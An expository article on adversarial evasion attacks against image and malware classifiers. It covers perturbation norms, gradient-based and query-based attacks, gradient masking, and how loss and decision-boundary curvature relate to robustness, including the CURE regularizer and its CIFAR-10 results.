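# Classifier curvature and evasion attacks: what tuning curvature secures, and why robustness in one norm can expose another

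## Evasion attacks, norms and the three meanings of curvature

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or images of handwritten digits into the ten numerals. In an evasion attack, someone slightly changes an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, although the input's true class stays the same. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST lists evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), along with poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, and attacks on privacy. Malware detection is perhaps the plainest case of evasion. As Carlini and Wagner observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an attacker defeats the detector's purpose by slightly changing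 a malicious file so that it still works but is labelled benign.

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and an attack moves an input across the surface between two regions. One proposed defence is to control how sharply that surface bends. Can this secure the classifier? And why does a classifier hardened against one kind of change so often stay open to another, or become more open to it? These questions matter because the defender has to train and release the model first, and the attacker then picks a method to suit it. Most defences are designed for a single kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, pointed out that these defences typically guarantee nothing against other kinds and sometimes make the model more vulnerable to them.

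Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. The classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x be an input that it correctly places in class c, d a distance, and ε the budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. An adversarial example is any valid input z with d(x, z) ≤ ε whose highest score belongs to a class other than c. The definition does not require the true label of z to be c. Researchers choose ε small enough that they can reasonably assume no change within the budget turns a real 3 into a real 7. For malware, this assumption needs a separate check, because no distance between feature lists measures whether the altered program still runs.

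Some classifiers also have a reject option, which lets them return no label for an input, such as one that lies far from all the training data. The attacker then needs an altered input that the classifier accepts but mislabels. The drawback is that the classifier also leaves some legitimate inputs unlabelled.

### Four ways to measure a change

The distance d is nearly always a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose an input has four features and the attacker changes them by δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm despite its name, counts the changed features and gives 2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4.

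The four numbers are close together for a vector this small, but they can be far apart in high dimensions. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One of 3,072 values moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 3,072 values move by 0.01 | 3,072 | 30.72 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

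Measured in ℓ∞, the faint noise in the last row is a hundred times smaller than the single large change, but measured in ℓ1 it is thirty times larger. A budget of 0.02 in ℓ∞ therefore allows the noise and excludes the single change, while a budget of 2 in ℓ1 does the reverse.

The ℓ∞ norm best fits faint noise spread over a whole image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified it by sensor precision, arguing that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. The ℓ0 norm suits an attacker who adds a few features to a malicious app and leaves thousands of others unchanged. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms fall in between. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, group ℓ2 with ℓ∞ as measures of dense changes and ℓ1 with ℓ0 as measures of sparse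 ones. None of the four norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged when they built attacks for three of them.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and budget. The figure means little unless all three are given. Changing the budget alone can reverse a comparison, because one model may be more robust to tiny changes and another to larger ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved the ℓ2 budget away from the customary value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, so measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit on the true value.

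### How the attacks work

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss L(x, y) is a number that training is meant to reduce, and it is large when the classifier gives the true class y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

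x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack moves every feature up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss, so one step uses the entire ℓ∞ budget. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a step with ε = 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. The method relies on the gradient at x to predict the loss out to ε, and that prediction may be wrong where the loss curves.

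Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. PGD can be much more effective than FGSM. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that one CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 38.0% of inputs under FGSM, but only 0.2% under twenty steps of PGD with the same budget.

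Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. On that basis they turned PGD into a defence, adversarial training, which solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

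where θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum trains the model on whatever the attack finds. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attackers they tried, a record at the time. S is usually a ball in one norm, which means the defender's guess about the attacker enters the training itself.

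FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the greatest damage. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that does the job. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f falls to zero or below exactly when the classifier puts x + δ in the class the attacker wants. The constant c weighs success against size, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still succeeds. They built versions for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0. Since ℓ0 has no usable gradient, that version works by elimination: it finds pixels that hardly affect the output, freezes them, and repeats with what remains. All three succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

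The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) also targets the ℓ0 norm. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) computed the Jacobian, a table showing how each class score responds to each input feature. The attack uses this table to pick the feature, or pair of features, that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others, changes it, and repeats. On MNIST, it reached the chosen class 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the features on average.

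Other attacks need no gradient from the target. An attacker can train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and submit them to the target, since many of them transfer. An attacker can also query the target directly. The method in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if the model's confidence scores move toward a misclassification, and then tries another. It needs only those scores, though *RobustBlack* (2024) cautions that complex images may take many queries and that performance varies considerably between architectures.

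### When a failed attack proves little

Gradient-free attacks also help defenders by exposing gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attack but leaves the decision boundary about where it was. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways defences do this. Some break the gradient with non-differentiable operations or numerical errors, some randomise it, and others make it explode or vanish over a long chain of computations.

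Croce and Hein give the example of multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000. The highest score is still the highest, so every decision and every adversarial example stays the same. But the probability of the winning class is now so near 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. They found a published CIFAR-10 defence with nearly the same problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work far better against it.

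A jagged loss surface can hinder an attack just as a flat one can. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss of a defence that applies random processing to each input and finds a spiky surface full of local minima, where plain gradient descent gets stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) recommends comparing attacks as one check for gradient masking. Attacks with access to the gradient should do better than those without, and if they do worse, the gradients are suspect.

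AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, builds this check into a standard test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for a smallest change, and the fourth is the Square Attack. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. RobustBench, the usual public ranking of robust models, still relied on it in 2026. Scionis and colleagues complain that such benchmarks do not cover sparse changes.

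### Steepness, loss curvature and boundary curvature

The rescaling example shows that a function's slope can change without moving the place where the function changes sign. There are three such properties to keep separate. Let F(x) be the score of one class minus the score of another, so the boundary between them is the set of points where F(x) = 0.

Steepness is the length of the gradient, ‖∇F(x)‖, or of the loss gradient if the loss is the function being studied. With a single input feature, it is |F′(x)|, the slope of the graph. A road that climbs one metre for every metre forward is steep, but it can be perfectly straight.

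Loss curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure it by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

which for one feature reduces to L″(x). Their picture has several loss curves leaving the same point at the same height and with the same slope. One runs straight and the others bend upward. Say the loss starts at 0 and the classifier errs once it reaches 1. The straight line L = x gets there at x = 1, while L = x + 2x² gets there at x = 0.5, so the attacker needs half the change. (The general bound carries the same idea into many dimensions.)

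Boundary curvature concerns the surface F(x) = 0 itself. With one feature that surface is a single point, and a point cannot bend, so the picture needs two features: the boundary is now a line on a map, and its curvature is how quickly a walker's heading turns along it. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R. In general, for a direction v of length 1 that runs along the boundary, the curvature is

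|vᵀ ∇²F(x) v| / ‖∇F(x)‖

Three functions of two features show how independent these quantities are. The second column is for F, and L behaves the same way.

| Function F(x₁, x₂) | Steepness at the boundary | Largest second derivative there | Boundary curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| exp(10x₁) − 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01(x₁² + x₂² − 1) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The first function is steep but has no curvature of any kind. The second bends sharply, but its boundary is the same straight line x₁ = 0. The third has almost no slope, but its boundary is a circle. Replacing 100x₁ with x₁ makes the first function a hundred times less steep, but a point at x₁ = 0.5 is still 0.5 from the boundary.

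A flat boundary doesn't prevent evasion either. Logistic regression has a linear score, w·x + b, so its boundary is perfectly flat. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s and got an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. If there are n features and the weights have average size m, changing every feature by ε can move the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

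Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Four years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that a more linear loss makes a network more robust, and noted that this ran against the earlier view. The two claims are compatible because Goodfellow and colleagues were describing steepness, the slope that many small weights add up to, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were comparing losses with the same slope but different amounts of bending.

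Loss curvature also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their raw scores are zero almost everywhere, even if the slope changes sharply between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore take the difference between the gradients at two points a finite distance h apart and divide it by h.

Published work calls all three properties "curvature", sometimes within one paper. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, write of "steep" and "flat" curvature, but they vary the lengthscale of a Gaussian process, a model that labels a new point by its similarity to the training points. Shortening the lengthscale confines each training point's influence to a smaller neighbourhood and makes the function steeper. It also changes the second derivatives. For a single Gaussian bump of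 fixed height, halving the lengthscale doubles the greatest slope and quadruples the second derivative at the peak. They found that a different lengthscale only changed which attack succeeded. This is therefore mostly evidence about steepness and locality, and it carries over only with caution to a network whose designers have penalised second derivatives alone.

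## How gradient and curvature set the distance to the decision boundary

A loss that bends upward reaches the point of error sooner than a straight one with the same starting slope, as the comparison of L = x with L = x + 2x² showed. But an image has thousands of features, and its loss can bend by a different amount in every direction. For this general case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived two bounds on how far an attacker must move the input, based on the steepness and curvature of the loss at that input. The bounds show why reducing steepness alone can achieve very little.

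### The quadratic bound

Suppose there are two classes and the classifier labels x correctly. The label becomes wrong once the loss rises to a threshold t. The usual log loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. For this loss, t is log 2, or about 0.69, because the predicted class switches when p drops to one half.

Write c for t − L(x), the amount by which the attacker must raise the loss. Write g for the gradient at x, H for the Hessian there, ν for the largest eigenvalue of H, and u for the matching eigenvector, which has length 1. The loss bends upward most sharply along u, and ν is its second derivative in that direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take ν to be zero or positive and assume that the loss near x follows its second-order expansion:

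L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

The attacker therefore needs the shortest change r, measured in ℓ2, for which

g·r + ½ rᵀHr ≥ c

The lower bound comes from the attacker's best case, in which g·r and rᵀHr are both as large as possible. For a change r of length s, g·r is at most ‖g‖s, when r points along the gradient, and rᵀHr is at most νs², when r points along u. Any successful change must therefore satisfy ‖g‖s + ½νs² ≥ c, and the smallest s that does so is the lower bound.

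For the upper bound, try one particular attack: walk along u, in whichever of its two directions the gradient also rises, until the loss has grown by c. The length of that walk satisfies |g·u|s + ½νs² = c, and the best attack cannot be longer than this one. Both solutions have the same form,

D(a) = (a/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/a²) − 1) = 2c / (a + √(a² + 2νc))

and the smallest successful change r* obeys

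D(‖g‖) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ D(|g·u|)

The right-hand form of D also holds at ν = 0, where it equals c/a. The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to u, because the best-case attack and the attack along u then follow the same path.

Setting c = 1 gives these values for the lower bound:

| Curvature ν | ‖g‖ = 1 | ‖g‖ = 0.5 | ‖g‖ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
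| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The curve x + 2x² is the entry for ν = 4 and a gradient of 1. Halving the gradient doubles the distance if the loss is linear, but at ν = 4 the distance only rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and at ν = 24 it hardly changes. This is because curvature adds most of the slope after the attacker leaves the input. On x + 2x², the slope rises from 1 at the input to 3 at the point of error, so reducing the gradient at the input removes only a small part of the climb.

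The upper bound on the distance never exceeds √(2c/ν), even when the gradient is zero, so a defender who reduces the gradient without changing c or ν cannot push the boundary further away than that. Reducing the gradient and the curvature together is much more effective. Starting from ν = 4 and a gradient of 1, halving the gradient multiplies the distance by about 1.2 and removing the curvature multiplies it by 2, but doing both multiplies it by 4.

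A defender who shrinks the gradient only by rescaling the loss gains nothing, because g, ν and c all shrink by the same factor and D stays the same.

These results hold only where the expansion approximates the loss well. If the loss is flat around x but rises sharply a little further out, g and ν are both near zero and the formula places the boundary far away when it is close. Comparing rows of the table also assumes that ν changes while c and g stay fixed, but training rarely changes only one of them. With more than two classes, the lower bound still holds because a classifier that gives the true class more than half the probability is correct. The upper bound may fail because a loss above log 2 no longer guarantees an error. The bounds are also specific to ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, a change of at most ε per feature can have an ℓ2 length of about 55ε, so an ℓ2 guarantee shrinks by that factor when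 restated in ℓ∞.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

To test whether robust networks are flatter, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, normally on CIFAR-10, then trained it for 20 more passes through the data using adversarial examples. They repeated this with 10 extra passes on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They generated the adversarial examples with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest input change that alters the classification by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear. Because they fine-tuned a trained network instead of training a new one, they could attribute what changed to the adversarial examples rather than to other differences in training.

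The Hessian for one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 eigenvalues and more than nine million entries. Computing all of it is costly, but multiplying it by a direction z takes only two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

The step h must be large enough to cross the kinks in piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks. For example, if a score has slope 1 up to x = 0.1 and slope 3 beyond it, its second derivative at 0 is zero, and a step of 0.05 also gives zero. A step of 0.2 crosses the kink and gives (3 − 1)/0.2 = 10, which better describes the change in slope for an attacker moving that far. Because the estimate depends on h, curvature values computed with different steps aren't directly comparable.

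Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the eigenvalues at 100 random test images and averaged the sorted lists to get what they call the curvature profile. The original network had a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, so its loss curved strongly in only a few directions. Fine-tuning shrank the large eigenvalues sharply on both datasets.

The gradient tends to point towards directions of high curvature, which is bad for the defender. The alignment |g·u|/‖g‖, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with roughly 0.02 for two random directions. High alignment also brings the upper and lower bounds on the distance to the boundary closer together. With c = 1, ν = 4 and a gradient norm of 1, the distance is between 0.50 and 0.61 at an alignment of 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 at an alignment of 0.90.

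They then attacked both versions of the CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The figures are robust accuracy.

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞ version) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between the simplest attack and the most thorough one fell from 37.8 points to 4.1. On a curved loss, the gradient changes direction as the image moves, so FGSM's single step becomes less accurate along the way, while PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. On a flat loss, the gradient hardly changes, so recomputing it helps little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find it somewhat paradoxical that adversarial training makes a network more robust and also makes simple attacks about as effective as complex ones.

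A small gap is a sign of flatness but not proof of robustness, because gradient masking can make FGSM and PGD both fail. The 56.9% figure dates from 2018, before AutoAttack, so it is best read as an upper limit.

Researchers still measure flatness in this way. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) averages the largest input-Hessian eigenvalue over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and reports generally smaller values for networks trained with its proposed loss. Other work on robustness uses "flatness" for how the loss responds to changes in the network's weights. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, uses the Hessian with respect to the weights. An evasion attacker cannot change the weights, so this curvature does not enter the bound.

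### Too linear or too curved?

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier claimed that networks are too linear. That claim concerns the top row of the first table, where the curvature ν is 0 and the distance is c/‖g‖, so a large gradient is enough to bring the boundary close. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the effect shown down a column, where the gradient stays the same and the curvature grows.

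Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary networks are nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of one-step attacks as evidence that networks behave almost linearly, but that success shows only that the slope is large enough for a single step to work. On the original ResNet-18, twenty steps did far more damage than one, which would not happen if the loss were close to linear out to the edge of the perturbation budget. These later measurements count against the earlier explanation, at least for that network and budget.

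The two groups also seem to recommend opposite defences. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. They reported that RBF networks, whose outputs decrease with distance from stored centres, could be less vulnerable. In contrast, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues want the loss to be more linear.

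Much of this conflict disappears once we specify which way the function bends and where. The loss L = x − x²/8 starts with the same slope as L = x but bends downward, so it reaches 1 at x = 1.17 instead of x = 1, which helps the defender. A function can also stay nearly constant around each training point and change in the empty space between classes. A deep network can do this, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a shallow linear model cannot, since it cannot be constant near its training points and still give them different outputs. The quadratic bound penalises only upward bending close to the input, so it doesn't rule out either kind of helpful nonlinearity.

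### How many directions lead across the boundary

Loss curvature at x helps set the distance to the nearest boundary point, while the curvature of the boundary itself has more to do with how many directions lead across it. For example, the nearest boundary point is 1 away from x whether the boundary is a circle of radius 1 centred on x, with the other class outside, or a straight line at distance 1. An attacker who can move x by up to 1.1 can cross the circle in any direction, but can cross the line only within about 25° of the perpendicular, which is roughly one direction in seven.

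When inputs have thousands of features, random noise is very unlikely to cross a flat boundary unless it is much larger than the distance to the boundary. A random step of length 1 is spread over d perpendicular directions, one for each feature, so it typically moves only about 1/√d towards the boundary. If the boundary is a distance D away, random noise must have a length of around √d · D to cross it, or about 55D on CIFAR-10. This also explains why training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

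In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied perturbations between random noise and an unrestricted attack. They let the attacker choose the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions. For a linear classifier, the length needed is about √(d/m) · D, where d is the number of input dimensions and D is the worst-case distance to the boundary. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions thus needs only about ten times the worst-case distance, which may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, they built the change entirely from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the altered image looked the same as the original.

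For curved boundaries they define curvature by fitting balls. At each boundary point, find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays within one class, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. The √(d/m) rule survives, up to constants, if

κD ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ is a constant close to 1 when m is large. The condition makes sense geometrically. A change of length √(d/m) · D travels mostly sideways, and over that distance a boundary with curvature κ drifts from its tangent by about ½κ(d/m)D². The drift stays small compared with D only if κD is small compared with m/d.

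Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. For subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension, the measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. They inferred that the boundaries bend very little. They did not compute κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices of the boundaries looked almost straight except where the regions of several classes meet.

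These networks had no special protection, so a network can have a nearly flat boundary and still be severely vulnerable. The theorem determines the ratio between random and worst-case noise but gives no lower bound on D.

A boundary that is flat in nearly every direction can still bend sharply in a few, and an attacker can exploit those few. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that causes errors on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, traced such changes to directions in which the boundary bows towards many different images at once. Measure lengths in units of D, and suppose the boundary bows inward with curvature at least κ along most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. Then some single change of length roughly

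1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

fools most images. With κ = 1/4 and m = 100 this comes to 2.4, far below the 55 that random noise needs against a flat boundary on CIFAR-10.

They looked for such a subspace in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They found the nearest boundary point for each of 100 training images, averaged the Hessians there, and kept the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Then they drew random vectors from that subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network. Single vectors drawn this way fooled nearly 85% of unseen validation images, about as many as an earlier algorithm that needed at least 2,000 training images. Slices in random directions looked flat because most of the boundary's curvatures are close to zero, which matches the 2016 results.

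The subspaces of different networks also overlapped, which helps explain why universal perturbations transfer. Each subspace contains many such perturbations, so retraining on a few of them leaves others available.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) caution in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere, and any useful measure of curvature depends on the chosen scale. They also note that the geometric argument applies to outward bends as well as inward ones. A boundary that bends away from an image on one side bends towards an image on the other, so reversing the bend may only move the problem to the other class.

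### Measuring the boundary in many dimensions

Slices of a decision boundary can be misleading. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows several slices of a network's boundary near an image, and the boundary looks highly curved, flat or very far away depending on the directions used.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary in the full input space. Starting from a test image, they searched for the shortest change that causes an error, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions, keeping pixel values within their valid range. They also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace spanned by these directions to see whether the boundary stayed close between the ones they had found.

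They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, each with a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. For the main curvature analysis, they used 50 of the images with ResNet-50 and replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function so that exact second derivatives exist. The next table shows accuracy when an image moves a given ℓ2 distance along the first or tenth direction.

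| ℓ2 length | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The figures come from the 100 test images, all of which both networks originally classified correctly. They appear to be scaled to each network's ordinary accuracy, 95.25% and 90.83%, so the 90.8% entries mean that all 100 images were still classified correctly.

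Every image has at least ten perpendicular directions in which a perturbation of length 0.5 fools the normally trained network. Random directions between them mostly reach the boundary at similar distances, and the distance grows smoothly and slowly as the subspace they span gets larger. Adversarial examples therefore fill a broad region around each image, which weakens the idea that they come from a few sharp spikes in the boundary that a defender might hope to remove.

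Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. The flattening was greater near the images than far from them, and more obvious in the subspaces the attack had found than in random ones. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

Near test images, the normally trained network's boundary tended to have negative average curvature, meaning that on balance it bowed away from the image. This is consistent with the account of universal perturbations, which relies on inward bends, because every boundary point examined had both inward and outward bends. An average over thousands of directions can be negative even when the boundary bows strongly inward along a few shared directions.

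Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis was wrong by about 150 on average, and one from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues by 0.1.

The smaller error looks harmless. In all nine spheres tested, it equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions. Computing every curvature correctly but averaging in an extra zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface, would produce exactly this error. With 3,072 features, the extra zero would hardly matter. The thesis formula is a more serious problem because it omits a normalisation of the gradient. The 85% fooling rate for universal perturbations still stands, because it counts misclassified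 images and does not depend on the size of any curvature.

### Correlation and cause

Paiton and colleagues report a positive correlation between vulnerability and boundary curvature. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing normal with adversarial training. Adversarial training simultaneously moves the boundary, flattens it, flattens the loss and turns the gradient towards the most curved direction, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributes to the robustness.

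Under the quadratic bound, lowering the loss curvature ν raises the guaranteed distance if c and g stay fixed and the expansion holds. No comparable result links boundary curvature to the distance to the nearest boundary point, as the circle and the line show. Lowering one kind of curvature also need not lower the other. Boundary curvature is a second derivative divided by the steepness, so if a network becomes less steep while its second derivatives stay the same, its boundary bends more sharply.

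In 2025, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues still described the link between flatter boundaries and robustness as "widely hypothesized" in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. They discard training images whose loss gradients stay large during training. Under standard training, they report robust accuracy up to 7% higher than with competing ways of choosing a subset. They attribute the gain to a smoother boundary, but they show that smoothing directly on an artificial set of 1,200 two-dimensional points, where training on the easiest 720 gave a visibly simpler boundary than training on all of them. Dropping the hard points also removes data from where the classes come close together, which could leave more room around the remaining points whether or not the boundary's shape matters.

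A better test is to change curvature deliberately. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with CURE, a training penalty on the curvature of the loss, and robustness rose without any training on adversarial examples. This is stronger evidence that curvature affects robustness, although the penalty can also change the gradient and the starting loss, which the bound holds fixed.

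## Training methods that reduce curvature, and how they fared under attack

CURE (curvature regularization) adds a penalty to the training loss for the curvature of the loss around each training image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it to test whether low curvature itself makes a network robust or is only a by-product of adversarial training.

### How the CURE penalty works

Take the Hessian H of the loss at a training image and call its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d. The penalty is the sum of their squares:

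λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²

Because the penalty squares each eigenvalue, the large ones dominate. An eigenvalue of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while one of 0.1 adds 0.01. Squaring also penalises downward bending as heavily as upward bending.

Computing every eigenvalue at every training step would cost far too much, but the same sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z whose entries are independent standard normal values. With the two-gradient estimate of Hz, the penalty becomes

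(1/h²) · average of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

On the curve L = x + 2x², the gradient is 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 0.5. With h = 0.5, the penalty is (3 − 1)²/0.25 = 16. The second derivative is 4, so the penalty equals its square.

Random directions are an inefficient choice because they have only a small component along the few directions of high curvature. The gradient is much better aligned with those, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one direction per image, the sign of the gradient scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1:

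z = sign(∇L(x)) / ‖sign(∇L(x))‖

Training then minimises

L(x) + γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where γ sets the weight of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h².

They chose the sign because they planned to test the network against ℓ∞ attacks, so the regularizer already favours that norm. A change to a single pixel value, the kind that suits an ℓ0 or ℓ1 attacker, is almost perpendicular to z, with a cosine of 1/√3,072, or about 0.02. The preference may be mild, because the plain gradient, the steepest direction in ℓ2, gave almost identical results, and the sum of squared eigenvalues over all directions also fell during training. However, all their reported robustness tests use ℓ∞ budgets.

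They fine-tuned normally trained networks for 20 passes through the data. The step h rose from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes and stayed there. The weight γ was 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for WideResNet-28-10, a larger network. A step of 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values changes each by about 0.027. The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, which would make this a tiny fraction of one grey level. If the step applies to pixels scaled between 0 and 1, the change is about 7 grey levels, close to the budget of 8 used in the tests. The scale matters to anyone reusing the method, because a penalty measured over a tiny step doesn't constrain the loss farther out.

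### CURE's results and later tests

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and measure | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
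| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, CURE raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. CURE also needed less computation, because each penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes about ten.

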